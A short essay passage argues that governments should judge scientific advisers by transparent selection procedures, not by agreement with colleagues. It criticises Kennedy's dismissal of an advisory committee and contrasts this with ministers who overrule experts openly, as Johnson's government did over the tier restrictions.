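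It makes more sense to judge new advisers by how the government chose whom to remove and whom to appoint than by whether they agree with most of their colleagues. Walter Froggatt disagreed with most of his colleagues about the cane toad, and he was right. A government that wants better advice can publish its standards in advance and apply them to everyone, including people it likes. It can score advisers' predictions, make members with a conflict of interest sit out the relevant votes, and give reasons for each dismissal. A procedure that really tests advisers will sometimes remove one who agrees with the minister.

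Kennedy's clean sweep does badly by this standard. He dismissed members whether or not they had declared a conflict, and he chose the replacements without showing that they were better at judging evidence. His complaint about having to wait until 2028 for a majority also suggests he cared about how the committee would vote. Since 1972, American law has required advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view and has barred whoever appoints them from inappropriately influencing their advice.

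A minister who disagrees with the experts about values doesn't need to replace them. Boris Johnson's government introduced its three tiers of restrictions although Vallance had warned that cases would probably rise, and everyone can now see that the government made that decision. If a minister instead appoints a committee that is sure to agree, the same decision looks like expert advice, and voters can't tell whom to blame if it goes wrong.
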